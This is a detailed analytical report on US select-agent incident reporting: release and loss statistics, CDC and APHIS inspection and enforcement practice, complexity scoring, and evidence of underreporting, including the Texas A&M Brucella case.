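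The nearest substitute is the number of Form 4 reports that unregistered laboratories filed after identifying a select agent. For each agency, the Federal Select Agent Program gives the share of all Form 4 reports that came from unregistered laboratories, which readers can use to estimate the yearly totals.

| Year | Releases from unregistered laboratories | Estimated identifications by unregistered laboratories | Releases per identification |
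|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 107 | 141 | 0.76 |
| 2023 | 128 | 231 | 0.55 |
| 2024 | 190 | 361 | 0.53 |

Releases rose by 78 percent in two years, but releases per identification fell by almost a third. Hospital laboratories may have become more careful, or they may have tested specimens from more infected patients. CDC received 143 reports of *Brucella melitensis* or *F. tularensis* in human specimens from all laboratories in 2022 and 306 in 2024.

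Identifications are a poor substitute, though. If a hospital exposed its staff to a culture and then sent it to a registered reference laboratory for identification, the exposure would count as a release from an unregistered laboratory, but the identification would count for a registered one. Some identifications also involve little danger to staff. Almost a quarter of those reported to CDC in 2024 were of genetic material from Eastern equine encephalitis virus, mostly found in animals and in insects or ticks.

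The count for 2025 will probably be lower, regardless of any change in safety, because three species of *Brucella* were removed from the list that January. Those species accounted for 240 of the 1,391 identifications reported to CDC in 2024.

### What zero thefts can tell us

A record of no thefts doesn't show that the risk of theft is zero, but it does limit how high the risk could be. Suppose that each entity has the same small probability *p* of reporting a theft in any year. The probability of seeing none in *n* entity-years is

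(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≈ e<sup>−*np*</sup>

The chance of a record with no thefts falls to 5 percent when *np* equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. If *p* were higher than 3/*n*, such a record would be less than 5 percent likely. Statisticians therefore use about 3/*n* as the 95 percent upper bound on the rate when *n* trials produce no events, which they call the rule of three.

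The program had 291 registered entities in 2015, 233 in 2021, 234 in 2022, 226 in 2023 and 230 in 2024. The number fell between 2015 and 2021, so it was between 233 and 291 in 2018, 2019 and 2020. These eight years total between 1,900 and 2,100 entity-years without a reported theft. With *n* at about 2,000, the upper bound on the theft rate is 1.5 per 1,000 entity-years, or roughly one theft every three years for a system of 230 entities.

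Including 2003 to 2014 tightens the bound. If the number of entities stayed between the 521 registered in 2003 and the 327 registered in 2013, the record covers roughly 6,000 to 8,000 entity-years, and the upper bound for a system of today's size drops to about one theft a decade. The data can't show whether the true rate is close to that bound or far below it, such as one theft in a thousand years.

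The same method applies to the lost shipment, but with about 4.7 in place of 3 because there was one event. One confirmed loss in 3,412 transfers is therefore compatible with a true loss rate as high as one in 700.

The calculation assumes that entities are alike, which they aren't. More importantly, it puts a limit only on *reported* thefts. Bacteria and viruses multiply, so a thief needs only a drop from a vial, and the next inventory would still find every vial in its place. An insider with approval, like the scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, would be well placed to do this. The rule of three is therefore useful for estimating thefts of whole vials from laboratories that count them, but provides very little information about thefts by careful insiders.

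### What the totals leave out

The public annual reports for 2022 to 2024 include examples of causes of release, such as bites, spills and needlesticks, but not the number of releases from each cause. The reports to Congress are more informative, and list the following causes for registered entities in three of the years:

| Cause of release | 2015 | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure of protective equipment worn by staff | 26 | 22 | 13 |
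| Handling an agent outside a safety cabinet | 29 | 11 | 8 |
| Equipment or mechanical failure | 13 | 9 | 19 |
| Needlestick or other sharp object | 11 | 10 | 12 |
| Spill | not counted | 9 | 16 |
| Departure from procedure | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Animal bite or scratch | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Escaped animal | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Failed decontamination or inactivation | 0 | 0 | 3 |

(Entities gave two causes in six of the 2020 reports, so that column adds up to more than 69.)

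Releases at unregistered laboratories differ so much from those at registered ones that a combined total is hard to interpret. Handling an agent outside a biosafety cabinet accounted for 109 of the 111 releases at unregistered laboratories in 2015, all 127 in 2018 and 84 of 89 in 2020. More needle training would prevent almost none of these, but it might prevent a sixth of the releases at registered entities.

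Needlesticks are also the steadiest part of the record. In the ten years between 2009 and 2020 that have figures, laboratories of both kinds reported between 10 and 18 a year, while total releases ranged from 158 to 250. People would rarely disagree about whether a needle broke the skin, whereas rule changes have added spills and torn gloves to the count at some times and removed them at others. Needlesticks are therefore probably a better guide than the total to the trend in actual accidents, though only if workers are equally willing to report them every year.

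The annual reports also don't identify where releases happened. The 2024 edition breaks down registrations, but not releases, by type of institution and biosafety level, and it doesn't name the agents involved in releases. Readers therefore can't calculate separate rates for universities and federal laboratories, or tell whether the eight entities approved for biosafety level 4 had more or fewer releases than the rest. Laboratories enter the biosafety level and the agent on every Form 3, so the program has the information.

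The published figures also don't break incidents down by severity, although laboratories must rate each one from negligible to high. In 2008 a cow in a brucellosis-free herd next to a facility researching the disease tested positive for it. The agencies suspended the research, and the Department of Agriculture imposed a $425,000 penalty. This was one of the few reported cases in which a select agent seems to have reached animals outside an experiment, but it counts as one release in the yearly total, as does a spill that a technician cleans up in ten minutes.

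Joseph Kanabrocki, then assistant dean for biosafety at the University of Chicago, told CIDRAP News that he would separate occupational exposures from thefts, losses and releases. In his view, some exposures are bound to happen, and they are different in kind from an uncontrolled release. Applied to the 2024 figures, his approach would move 231 of the 273 releases into a separate category for occupational exposures.

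## How does the regulator use the reports in inspections?

CDC uses a theft, loss or release report mainly to deal with the incident it describes. A report can also lead to an inspection of the laboratory, but this seems to be rare, and the published scoring system that determines how often CDC inspects an entity assigns no points for reported incidents. FSAP could also use the reports to help other laboratories avoid the same accidents, but this use is the least publicly documented of the three.

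### From report to closed file

The fullest public account of how CDC handles a report is a flowchart in HHS OIG's *Entities' Experiences and Perceptions of Reporting the Theft, Loss, or Release* (2018). HHS OIG is the health department's inspector general, which audits the department's programs and can fine laboratories. It based the flowchart on policies and guidance, not case files, so the flowchart shows how CDC is supposed to handle reports.

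In the earlier example of the needlestick with *F. tularensis*, CDC logs the university's first email and then its Form 3. Staff decide whether a theft, loss or release occurred, which of the three it was, and how much risk it posed to public health. If they decide nothing reportable happened, CDC sends the university a letter of "no findings" and closes the file.

A needlestick counts as a release, so CDC checks that the university has contacted the public health agencies named in its incident response plan. CDC also notifies other federal agencies if appropriate. For the missing anthrax vial, CDC would carry out a security review and check that the laboratory had contacted the law enforcement agencies named in its plan.

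CDC then looks for the factors that contributed to the incident and may visit the laboratory to collect more information. It sends the university a signed letter with its findings and the steps the university should take to prevent a recurrence. For the needlestick, the letter might recommend a device that holds the mouse still, so nobody has to grip it by hand. The university must reply, and CDC closes the file if it considers the reply sufficient. Otherwise the two sides keep corresponding until they resolve the problem, and CDC may visit again.

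Site visits are optional at every stage, so CDC can open and close a case without visiting the laboratory. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, inspectors who visit after a release may check that the laboratory has made its corrections or offer technical advice.

CDC also assigns each event to one of four risk categories: minimal or no exposure, potential exposure, possible occupational illness, and occupational illness. An earlier HHS OIG review, *CDC Generally Met Its Inspection Goals for the Federal Select Agent Program* (2017), found that from 2013 to 2015 CDC put 283 of 287 releases in the "potential exposure" category. With 99 percent of releases in one category, the categories are little help in deciding which releases warrant an inspection.

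CDC had noticed a similar problem with the word "release". Its 2015 internal review, *Division of Select Agents and Toxins*, noted that the term covered both a vial spilled inside a safety cabinet and a possible escape of anthrax spores into the surrounding community. A revised Form 3, approved in October 2017, added fields for the type of release and the type of exposure. The risk ratings have since become less lopsided, with 42 of the 273 releases in 2024 judged to carry minimal or no risk.

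A report can also be left out of the totals because of how the regulator classifies it. When one laboratory reported a missing vial and found it shortly afterwards, CDC recorded an "incident", a label for events that don't meet the definition of a theft, loss or release. *Controls Over Select Agents* (2021), an audit by the Department of Agriculture's inspector general, found that APHIS had left 13 losses and three releases out of its reports to Congress for 2017 to 2019. APHIS officials did not consider material lost if the laboratory eventually found it, even though the regulations require laboratories to report losses of material they later recover. For comparison, the published totals for 2018 and 2019 add up to 21 losses.

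### Which inspections an incident can trigger

CDC carried out 500 inspections at 275 entities from 2013 to 2015, and HHS OIG divided the inspections into eight types. The Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) now uses six types. The 2024 figures below come from FSAP and include APHIS inspections, so the two columns aren't directly comparable.

| Type of inspection | Purpose | CDC, 2013–2015 | CDC and APHIS, 2024 |
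|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal | Review an entity's whole program, usually every three years | 273 | 24 |
| Verification | Review part of a program, often to check that the entity has fixed earlier problems | 130 | 141 |
| New space (now "amendment assessment") | Check new rooms or other changes to a registration | 26 | 15 |
| Compliance | Follow up a specific problem, such as a reported incident or a complaint | 25 | 2 |
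| Maximum containment | Check the highest-containment laboratories every year | 20 | 9 |
| Reinspection | Check that an entity has fixed an unresolved compliance problem | 14 | – |
| New entity | Check an applicant before registration | 10 | 5 |
| Investigation | Follow up a complaint of severe noncompliance | 2 | – |
| Total | | 500 | 196 |

Compliance inspections are the only type that HHS OIG describes as a response to a theft, loss or release. Of the 25 that CDC carried out in those three years, 20 were unannounced, compared with 95 of all 500 inspections. For unannounced inspections, the lead inspector now contacts the responsible official the day before or on the day itself, according to 2024 training slides from the Federal Select Agent Program.

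Entities reported 341 events to CDC over the same period, or about 14 for every compliance inspection. Probably fewer than 1 in 14 reports led to a compliance inspection, because some inspections may have followed complaints, but one inspection could also have covered several reports from the same entity.

The 500 inspections produced 8,111 observations, which are inspectors' written findings of possible noncompliance. Every entity had at least two, the median was 22, and one had 161. Biosafety and security accounted for 61 percent of the observations, while less than half a percent concerned the duty to report incidents. Unannounced compliance inspections produced a median of nine observations, compared with 22 for unannounced renewal inspections, presumably because inspectors examine one problem in a compliance inspection and the entire program in a renewal.

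Compliance inspections had almost disappeared by 2024. There was one in 2023. In 2024, two of the 196 inspections were primarily for compliance, and one maximum containment inspection also served that purpose. Registered entities reported 83 releases that year.

Inspectors may now follow up on incidents during other visits. FSAP describes a verification inspection as a review of the parts of a registration with the highest risk of compliance problems, and it carried out 141 in 2024. Renewal inspections cover the previous three years, according to HHS OIG's *Entities Generally Met Federal Select Agent Program Internal Inspection Requirements* (2018), so an inspector could well ask about a needlestick from two years earlier. It's hard to tell how often this happens. In its 2024 slides on preparing for an inspection, FSAP advises laboratories to have their safety plans, equipment certificates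 and internal inspection records ready, but doesn't mention past incident reports.

The Federal Select Agent Program carried out fewer inspections of all kinds in 2025, when a lapse in government funding limited its work for 43 days. It issued 164 final inspection reports that year, seven of them for 2024 inspections, and had 12 still to issue for inspections in December. This implies about 169 inspections, down from 196. In two inspections, inspectors found violations serious enough for the program to demand urgent action.

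### Compliance actions and referrals

When an entity has serious or repeated problems, CDC can take a compliance action, such as a corrective action plan, a suspension or a referral to another agency. From 2013 to 2015, CDC took 70 such actions against 40 entities, about one in seven.

Fifty of the 70 actions were referrals:

- 25 to the agricultural side of FSAP, involving nine entities;
- 19 to the FBI, involving 15 entities;
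- six to HHS OIG, involving five entities.

CDC refers possible crimes to the FBI, possible breaches of the health department's rules to HHS OIG, and apparent breaches of Department of Agriculture rules to the agricultural program. The agricultural program also handles possible violations at CDC's own laboratories, because CDC would otherwise be investigating itself.

Every referral to the FBI or the agricultural program was made either because the entity had reported that it couldn't find one or more vials in its inventory or because there had been a problem with how it used or stored select agents. The agencies closed all 44 cases without criminal charges or any other action. This fits CDC's findings on the losses, since 24 of the 37 reported in those years were inventory discrepancies. But a laboratory that reported a missing vial could still face an FBI inquiry.

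HHS OIG had closed five of its six cases by May 2017. The other 20 compliance actions were 16 corrective action plans and four suspensions. CDC suspended two entities for unauthorized transfers or giving unauthorized people access, one for inadequate containment procedures, and one for failings in areas like training, record-keeping and security. It later reinstated all four. These were penalties for violations, not for accidents, although some of the violations may have come to light through incident reports.

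CDC didn't always treat similar incidents alike. In 2016 GAO examined cases in which laboratories thought they had killed a pathogen but some of it survived. FSAP had referred such cases at various laboratories for investigation, but it didn't refer two that occurred in 2014 within the health department, which includes CDC. GAO found that the program had no consistent written criteria for deciding which cases to refer.

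The Federal Select Agent Program now has a public guide, *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*, that sorts violations into low, moderate and serious. A copying error in an inventory is low, and failing to carry out annual internal inspections is moderate. A release that could have infected someone is serious if the laboratory hasn't identified the root cause. Repeated incidents are also serious if the laboratory hasn't done enough to prevent another.

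This policy gives laboratories a reason to investigate accidents properly. If the university reports that the mouse "moved unexpectedly" and looks no further, an inspector could cite the university for a serious violation. If it reports the one-handed technique and changes that technique, the inspector should treat the same needlestick much less seriously. But a candid report that mentions the near miss in May gives the inspector evidence of a repeated incident that the university failed to correct.

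In 2024 FSAP did not suspend or revoke any registrations. It referred one entity to the Department of Agriculture's enforcement office over its inventory and records, and one entity started a corrective action plan. FSAP also notified the FBI of 14 matters. Nine were the year's reported losses, and two were discoveries of select agents that were in unregistered space or not listed in the inventory. The other three involved a trespasser who didn't reach a registered area, a former employee associated with a loss, and a suspected phishing email.

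The FBI now hears automatically of every reported loss, so a notification may mean only that a technician forgot to cross a vial off a list. These 14 notifications therefore don't show that FSAP is stricter than it was from 2013 to 2015, when CDC made 19 referrals to the FBI.

### Do reported incidents determine whom CDC inspects?

A regulator with limited staff could use incident reports to decide which laboratories to visit most often. In February 2016 CDC was drafting a method to score each entity by its complexity, using factors such as size and biosafety level, and planned to schedule inspections based on the score. HHS OIG reviewed the drafts and found that CDC had no way to combine an entity's records into a broader picture of its risk over time. OIG's examples of information to include were whether the entity had reported incidents, how risky those incidents were, and whether CDC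 had taken compliance action against it.

In October 2017, GAO reported that some of the experts and laboratory representatives it consulted worried that inspections weren't aimed at the riskiest activities, partly because the program had never formally assessed which activities those were. GAO recommended that CDC and APHIS make that assessment and target their inspections accordingly.

By September 2020 FSAP was scheduling inspections with a new score, and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Complexity Scoring of Entities* (2022), a set of slides for responsible officials, lists the points. The total score is the sum of two parts:

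- The registration score reflects what the entity is registered to do. It includes up to 30 points for size, 10 for possessing an agent, up to 30 for the agent's risk group, 30 for a Tier 1 agent, and 10 to 30 for work with animals, depending on the species and caging.
- The compliance score reflects past trouble. A suspension adds 100 points and a corrective action plan 50 to 100. A partial suspension, "action" by the FBI or an inspector general, and severe inspection observations each add 5 to 50.

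FSAP leadership sets the exact number of compliance points and how long they stay on the score, based on how serious the problem was and how long the entity took to fix it.

The university with the needlestick might have 10 points for size, 10 for possession, 20 for *F. tularensis* as a risk group 3 agent, 30 because the agent is also Tier 1, and 10 for mice, for a total of 80. According to FSAP's 2024 slides, CDC is likely to inspect an entity with a score below 100 once between renewals, and one with 100 or more every year. A needlestick itself adds no points, so the university would stay at 80 however many needlesticks it had. A severe inspection observation worth 20 points would raise its score to 100 and move it to yearly inspections.

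FSAP has dealt with only part of the 2017 finding. The score now includes past compliance actions, but its published criteria still leave out reported incidents and their risk. An incident can affect the score indirectly if an inspector later cites the laboratory for failing to find the cause or for letting it happen again. A missing vial might affect the score more directly if notifying the FBI counts as FBI "action", but this is unclear from the slides.

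There is a good argument for leaving reports out of the score. If each reported release added ten points, the university would reach 100 after reporting two torn gloves, while another with the same agents and accidents could stay at 80 by reporting neither. FSAP doesn't show entities their scores, but responsible officials would soon notice that the laboratories with the most reports had the most inspections. CDC has also worried that entities with no reports for several years may be more dangerous than those that report regularly. If so, it isn't clear whether a report should raise or lower an entity's score.

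The argument is weaker for serious or repeated accidents. Five needlesticks in a year from the same technique would be a reason to visit soon, and FSAP's severity policy already treats a failure to correct repeated incidents as serious. If the score leaves these out, someone at FSAP has to notice the pattern and decide to act on it.

The score also matters less on the agricultural side, where APHIS annually inspects every entity it leads. The program's database fills in most of the registration score automatically from entities' registration forms. FSAP staff check the scores, but USDA OIG found errors in the underlying records. For one entity, the database was missing 15 strains that the entity's own records listed, and it included 23 that they didn't.

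### What other laboratories learn

Combining reports from many laboratories can reveal causes that no single laboratory would notice. Form 3 collects much of the information needed for this, including root causes and corrective actions for releases. In 2015, CDC's internal review recommended analyzing trends and looking for links between negative inspection findings and the kind of work an entity does. CDC published a study of inspection findings in 2017, but there is less evidence of similar work on incident reports.

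For a 2016 review, FSAP told GAO that it knew of 10 incidents of incomplete inactivation from 2003 to 2015, but GAO found another 11. Laboratories often kill, or "inactivate", a pathogen so that people can study or ship it without high containment. If some of it survives, it can reach people who have no protection, as happened when a Defense Department laboratory accidentally shipped live anthrax bacteria, which the department acknowledged in May 2015.

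The program had missed more than half of these inactivation failures, largely because its reporting forms didn't require laboratories to identify them. It therefore didn't know how often or why inactivation failed, which made it hard to write guidance on preventing failures. GAO recommended changing the forms. By its 2020 report to Congress, the program at least listed failed inactivation among the causes of releases.

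In 2017 GAO also asked the program to decide what more it could tell laboratories about incidents and violations. There was no consensus on how much it could share without creating a security risk. In May 2018 CDC and APHIS decided to share common violations found during inspections, with their causes and recommended corrections, as well as common equipment failures and good practices. Apart from the equipment failures, little on this list would have to come from incident reports.

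FSAP can reach the people who could use such lessons. In 2024 it held three webinars, each with at least 250 attendees, and a workshop for 241 people, and it sent out 36 electronic bulletins. The topics it lists for these events include inspections, regulatory citations and the checks required for high-containment laboratories. FSAP's annual report for 2024 doesn't analyze why the reported accidents happened.

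The letter about the needlestick goes only to the university that reported it. A laboratory in another state may hold its mice the same way and not know that someone has already been injured doing so. FSAP could describe the technique in a bulletin under the secrecy rule, as long as it didn't name the university.

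## Do laboratories report everything they should?

Laboratories probably don't report everything they should, though nobody has measured how much they leave out. Texas A&M University failed to tell CDC about a worker's infection for a year. Reports to CDC also rose steeply between 2004 and 2010, which almost certainly means that laboratories were leaving out most incidents at the start. In 2017 federal investigators surveyed 21 registered entities and found no evidence of underreporting, but the survey would probably have missed any that existed.

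### Most entities reported nothing

From 2013 to 2015, 201 of the 275 entities that CDC oversaw reported no thefts, losses or releases, according to HHS OIG. The other 74 reported 341 events. Their median was two events, and one entity reported 56.

If all the entities had the same underlying rate, they would average 341/275, or 1.24 events each, and some would have none by luck. The Poisson distribution describes counts of independent events that happen at a steady average rate. It gives the probability of exactly *k* events when the average is *λ*:

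P(*k*) = *λ*<sup>*k*</sup> e<sup>−*λ*</sup> / *k*!

For *k* = 0, this simplifies to e<sup>−*λ*</sup>. With an average of 1.24, the probability of no events is 0.29, so we would expect about 80 of the 275 entities to report nothing. Chance might move that number by 15 in either direction, but not to 201.

The entities must therefore have differed in how many incidents they had, in what share of them they reported, or in both. The number of entities that reported nothing is little help in telling which, as two invented examples show. In the first, every entity reports all its incidents, but 230 entities average one incident every 20 years while the other 45 average 2.3 a year. About 198 entities would report nothing in three years. In the second, all 275 entities average 4.5 incidents in three years, and 200 of them hide all of theirs. About 201 entities would report nothing, and about 900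 incidents would be missing from the record.

The second example can't be right as it stands, because an entity that averages 4.5 incidents would almost never have 56. The entity that reported 56 was one of only six approved for biosafety level 4, and it had more lead scientists and more select agents than any other. So entities do differ in how many incidents they have. But even without that entity, the same calculation predicts 97 entities with no reports, less than half the actual number.

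The number of laboratories doesn't seem to explain the gap either. The 233 entities that stayed registered throughout the three years averaged four laboratories each. If that average holds for all 275 entities, there were about 1,100 laboratories, with an average of 0.31 reported events each. At that rate, an entity with one laboratory would have a 73 percent chance of reporting nothing, and an entity with more laboratories would have a lower chance. Since 73 percent of all entities reported nothing, nearly every entity would need to have had just one laboratory, which conflicts with the average of four.

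The number of incidents probably depends more on the work laboratories do than on how many laboratories there are. One may keep a few vials in a freezer and rarely open them, while another infects animals every week. If a small share of laboratories does most of the hands-on work, honest reporting could produce these figures. Poor reporting by small entities could also produce them, since some may not know what they have to report. To distinguish the two explanations, CDC would need to know how much hands-on work each entity does and compare entities with similar workloads.

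### The inspector general's survey

CDC was worried about the entities that had filed no reports, and asked HHS OIG to find out how entities experienced the reporting process. HHS OIG started with the 233 continuously registered entities and narrowed them down to 75 that had a renewal inspection in 2015. It then chose 22 to get a mix of sizes, types of institution and compliance histories. One had left the program, so the results cover 21. Unlike a random sample, a purposive sample like this can't show how common an experience is among entities in general.

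The entities answered an online survey in March and April 2017. Fourteen said they had reported at least one event since registering, although four of these had reported nothing from 2013 to 2015. The other seven said they had never reported an event because they had never had one that required a report.

Ten of the 21 named something that discouraged reporting or might do so, and eight of the ten named fear of negative consequences. Some entities named more than one obstacle:

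| Obstacle | Had reported (14 entities) | Had never reported (7 entities) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any obstacle | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Fear of negative consequences | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Fear of punishment | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Fear of a damaged reputation | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Other or unspecified fear | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Burdensome, restrictive process | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Staff busy responding to the incident | 0 | 1 | 1 |

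Among the entities that had fears about reporting, all three that had never reported were afraid of punishment. Those that had reported mentioned their reputation more often. The groups are too small to support a firm conclusion, but the difference is what we would expect if reporting led to less punishment than people imagine. CDC told HHS OIG that reports don't automatically result in penalties or fines.

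One entity worried because of its own experience. CDC inspected it while it was moving to new laboratory space, found problems with its documentation, and put it on a corrective action plan. The inspectors found no safety problems or unreported incidents, but the entity felt that their report implied "we were all going to jail". Congress later requested parts of the inspection report, someone leaked them, and a journalist portrayed the case as a major breach in which select agents had gone missing. Congress can also obtain incident reports, so a laboratory might reasonably fear the same outcome after filing a Form 3.

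Eleven of the 21 entities suggested making reporting nonpunitive and making sure staff knew it was. One wanted FSAP to "decriminalize" the process. But 20 named benefits of reporting, most often improvements to procedures.

HHS OIG concluded that it had no evidence that any of the 21 entities was underreporting. This is weak reassurance, because HHS OIG didn't verify the entities' answers and can fine entities for breaking the rules. Admitting to a concealed release would have risked a penalty, so officials were likely to say they had had no incidents, whether or not that was true.

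HHS OIG checked the inspection records of the seven entities that had never reported and found that from 2013 to 2015 CDC had not cited any of them for breaking the reporting rule. But only 28 of the 8,111 observations in those years concerned that rule. Even if each had gone to a different entity, only about one entity in ten would have received one, and seven entities chosen at random would have had a nearly even chance of receiving none.

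The characteristics of the seven entities with no reports are better evidence in their favor. They averaged three laboratories and two lead scientists, compared with nine and four for the entities that had reported. Three of them worked at biosafety level 2 or below, and one only stored select agents. But they had held their registrations for an average of 12 years. At the 2013–2015 average rate, an entity would report about five events in that time. To have an even chance of reporting none, it would need a rate about one-seventh of the average. A rate that low is plausible for a storage site, but less plausible for a laboratory that regularly handles pathogens at level 3.

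The survey also couldn't detect some kinds of underreporting, because it asked responsible officials, who can't disclose an incident they were never told about, such as a technician's torn glove. An anonymous survey of staff would be a better test. One in Belgium, covering 2007 to 2012, uncovered many previously unknown incidents, according to *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*. It implied about 1,000 possible accidents a year across the country. That figure isn't comparable with FSAP's, because it covers all pathogens and includes clinical laboratories, and only a quarter of the respondents worked at level 3.

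### Texas A&M, 2006 to 2008

The best-documented failure to report, which GAO examined, happened at Texas A&M University. On February 9, 2006, a scientist who normally worked with tuberculosis bacteria helped with an experiment that turned *Brucella* into an aerosol. She knew how to operate the aerosol chamber, but she was not approved to work with *Brucella* or trained in its specific dangers. She became infected while cleaning the chamber, and nobody noticed the infection at the time.

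CDC inspectors made a routine visit 13 days later and found nothing wrong. According to GAO, they had no way of knowing about the exposure. The university hadn't told CDC that it was doing aerosol work with *Brucella*, so the inspectors had no reason to check the training or risk assessments for it.

The scientist fell ill more than six weeks after the experiment. Her doctor thought she had the flu. When she got worse, a specialist found an unidentified microorganism in her blood, and she remembered the experiment. The state public health laboratory confirmed *Brucella* on April 16, about nine weeks after the exposure. She told the appropriate people at the university, which then failed to tell CDC immediately as the law required.

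A year later a watchdog group found out by chance while reading unrelated documents it had obtained under Texas's freedom of information law. Insurance Journal's *Report Finds Accidents at Nation’s High-Risk Biolabs Increasing* (2007) identifies the group as the Sunshine Project, run by Edward Hammond. The university then notified CDC, which on April 20, 2007, ordered it to stop work with *Brucella*.

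CDC's inspectors also found raised levels of antibodies to *Coxiella burnetii*, the cause of Q fever, in several workers. The university hadn't reported these either. It filed a Form 3 on April 24, but then disputed whether the workers had caught anything on its premises. One had previously worked in a laboratory in China where the bacterium was present, and another claimed to have had high levels for years. The inspectors had found only antibodies, which suggest an exposure without proving when or where it happened, but news reports described three Q fever infections.

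For a while the university reported every new case of raised antibodies. It then stopped, and told CDC that an exposure should count only once the worker had symptoms. CDC disagreed. Only about half of people infected with *C. burnetii* show symptoms, so the university's definition would have missed about half of the infections and every exposure that didn't cause an infection.

On June 30, 2007, CDC suspended all the university's work with select agents. A report in August listed many safety violations, including the unreported incidents, and CDC extended the suspension until the university dealt with them. In February 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million, an unprecedented amount for the program, after disagreeing with HHS OIG about the number of violations.

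One case can't show how often incidents go unreported. But a confirmed infection is much harder to overlook than a spill or a torn glove, and neither the reporting duty nor an inspection revealed this one. Hammond told reporters that he didn't think it was an isolated event. Richard Besser, a senior CDC official, acknowledged that the agency worried about missing unreported infections. Experts whom GAO consulted thought it highly probable that many incidents go unreported because they have no serious consequences.

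### Incidents that nobody notices

At Texas A&M, the exposure went unnoticed in February 2006, and the university knew about the infection from April but didn't report it. These are separate problems, so the share of incidents that reach the regulator, which the earlier formula called *p*, is best split in two:

reported rate = *r* × *d* × *s*

The reported rate of incidents is *r* × *d* × *s*, where *r* is the true rate, *d* is the share of incidents that staff detect, and *s* is the share of detected incidents that the laboratory reports. Suppose there are ten incidents a year for every 1,000 workers, staff detect 60 percent of them, and laboratories report half of those. The reported rate is three per 1,000. If regular blood tests raise *d* to 90 percent, the reported rate rises to 4.5, and the laboratories look 50 percent more dangerous even though they have only become better at detecting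 incidents.

GAO's barriers to reporting include fear of punishment, embarrassment, and having to go through several layers of management. These all reduce *s*, while not realizing that an infection came from the laboratory reduces *d*. A promise of confidentiality might encourage people to report what they know, but it wouldn't have helped anyone at Texas A&M notice the exposure in February.

The formula helps explain why reports to CDC rose from 16 in 2004 to 269 in 2010. The number of people with approval stayed at about 10,000 a year, so if *d* and *s* had been constant, the accident rate would have had to rise about seventeenfold. Infection counts suggest that it didn't, since the government's reports to Congress record seven infected workers from 2003 to 2006 and five from 2007 to 2010. Such a rise should have produced many more infections, which should be harder to miss than most other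 incidents because an infected worker usually becomes ill.

If *r* stayed the same, we can estimate how incomplete the early reports were. Because *d* × *s* can't be greater than 1, it was at most 16/269, or 6 percent, in 2004. Much of the growth came from unregistered laboratories, but registered entities also reported far more by 2010. Even if registered entities had sent all 16 of the 2004 reports, that would be only about an eighth to a sixth of the number they sent in 2010.

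These percentages are too low if many of the later reports described things that weren't really incidents, as some did. *Pathogen Security* notes that 88 of the 727 reports from 2004 to 2010 were of losses, and only one of those losses was confirmed. A more complete formula would add a term for false alarms, which probably also increased as laboratories became more cautious.

The guidance that CDC officials thought had contributed to the rise came out on February 27, 2008. The National Select Agent Registry's *SA Gram*, a list of notices to laboratories, gives that date and lists additional example scenarios on June 15, 2010. Texas A&M's million-dollar settlement also came in February 2008, so the yearly totals can't show whether the clearer instructions or the warning from the settlement had more effect.

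More entities seem to have started reporting, too. According to Insurance Journal, journalists who reviewed confidential reports from 2003 to August 2007 found accidents at 44 laboratories, when the government had approved 409. From 2013 to 2015, 74 of 275 entities reported at least one event. The two counts may not cover the same kinds of event, but the difference is what one would expect if the duty to report had become better known.

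At the Army's infectious disease institute, the incident rate at biosafety level 4 rose nearly fivefold in 2011, when the institute began recording pinholes and small tears in outer gloves. The rate at level 3 barely changed, from 0.084 to 0.081 percent of entries. Potential exposures fell from three to one at level 4 and from 15 to nine at level 3, according to CIDRAP News. If staff entered the level 4 laboratories about as often as in 2010, they had about 29 incidents in 2011, only one of which was a potential exposure.

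The institute had looked harder for incidents and widened its definition of them. A regulator who didn't know this might have concluded that the laboratory's safety had collapsed in a year.

Something similar may have happened nationally. Failures of protective equipment accounted for 12 of the 395 potential releases from 2003 to 2009, or 3 percent, according to CIDRAP News' *395 mishaps at US labs risked releasing select agents* (2011). From 2013 to 2015 they accounted for 53 of 287, or 18 percent. The earlier figures probably include unregistered laboratories, whose accidents mostly happen on open benches, so the share among registered entities may have been higher than 3 percent. Even so, it seems more likely that laboratories began to report failures they had previously ignored or never noticed than that gloves and masks became so much worse.

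This also makes entities harder to compare. Some of the 74 that reported events may have had more accidents than the rest, but others may have checked their gloves more carefully.

### Should exposures have a separate form?

One entity in the 2017 survey proposed a separate form for releases. Form 3 also covers thefts and losses, and the entity thought many laboratories associated this grouping with illegal activity and punishment. A technician who pricks a thumb might hesitate to report it through the same process used for stolen anthrax. Joseph Kanabrocki, the biosafety specialist who wanted to separate occupational exposures from thefts and losses, also argued that treating infections as a workplace health matter would encourage a culture of reporting.

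Releases made up about 97 percent of incident reports in 2024, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *2024 FSAP Annual Report Infographic*, and most of them involved someone's exposure at work. The program has already given releases somewhat more prominence in its reporting form, Form 3. The form's title used to begin with theft, but a later version, APHIS/CDC's *Report of a Release/Loss/Theft*, puts release first and gives it a section of its own.

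Keeping the categories together also makes sense because a laboratory often doesn't know at first which kind of incident it has. Between 2013 and 2015, one entity couldn't find an insect infected with a select agent. If someone had miscounted, there was no loss, but if the insect had escaped, it could have infected people. CDC recorded a loss with potential exposure, then investigated and decided that a miscount was likely. In another case, Oklahoma State University couldn't account for an infected dead mouse and concluded that an employee had probably left it in a cage that was later sterilized. With separate forms, each laboratory would have had to guess what had happened to choose one.

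A release can also be a clue to a theft that an inventory might miss. GAO described how hard it would have been to detect a theft from the flask of spores kept by Bruce Ivins, the Army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters and who died before any trial. The flask originally held 1,000 milliliters, with about 30 billion spores in each milliliter. Someone could have replaced some of the liquid with water, and the normal error in counting spores could have hidden a loss of up to 5 percent, or 1.5 trillion spores.

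In December 2001 a coworker told Ivins that she might have been exposed to anthrax, and he tested and cleaned her desk without recording it or telling his superiors. After he took more unauthorized samples in April 2002, a wider inspection found that the bacteria had spread outside the secure rooms. GAO didn't connect this contamination to the letters. But spores in an office could be the only visible sign that someone has taken material out, and an agency that treated contamination only as a workplace health matter might not check the inventory.

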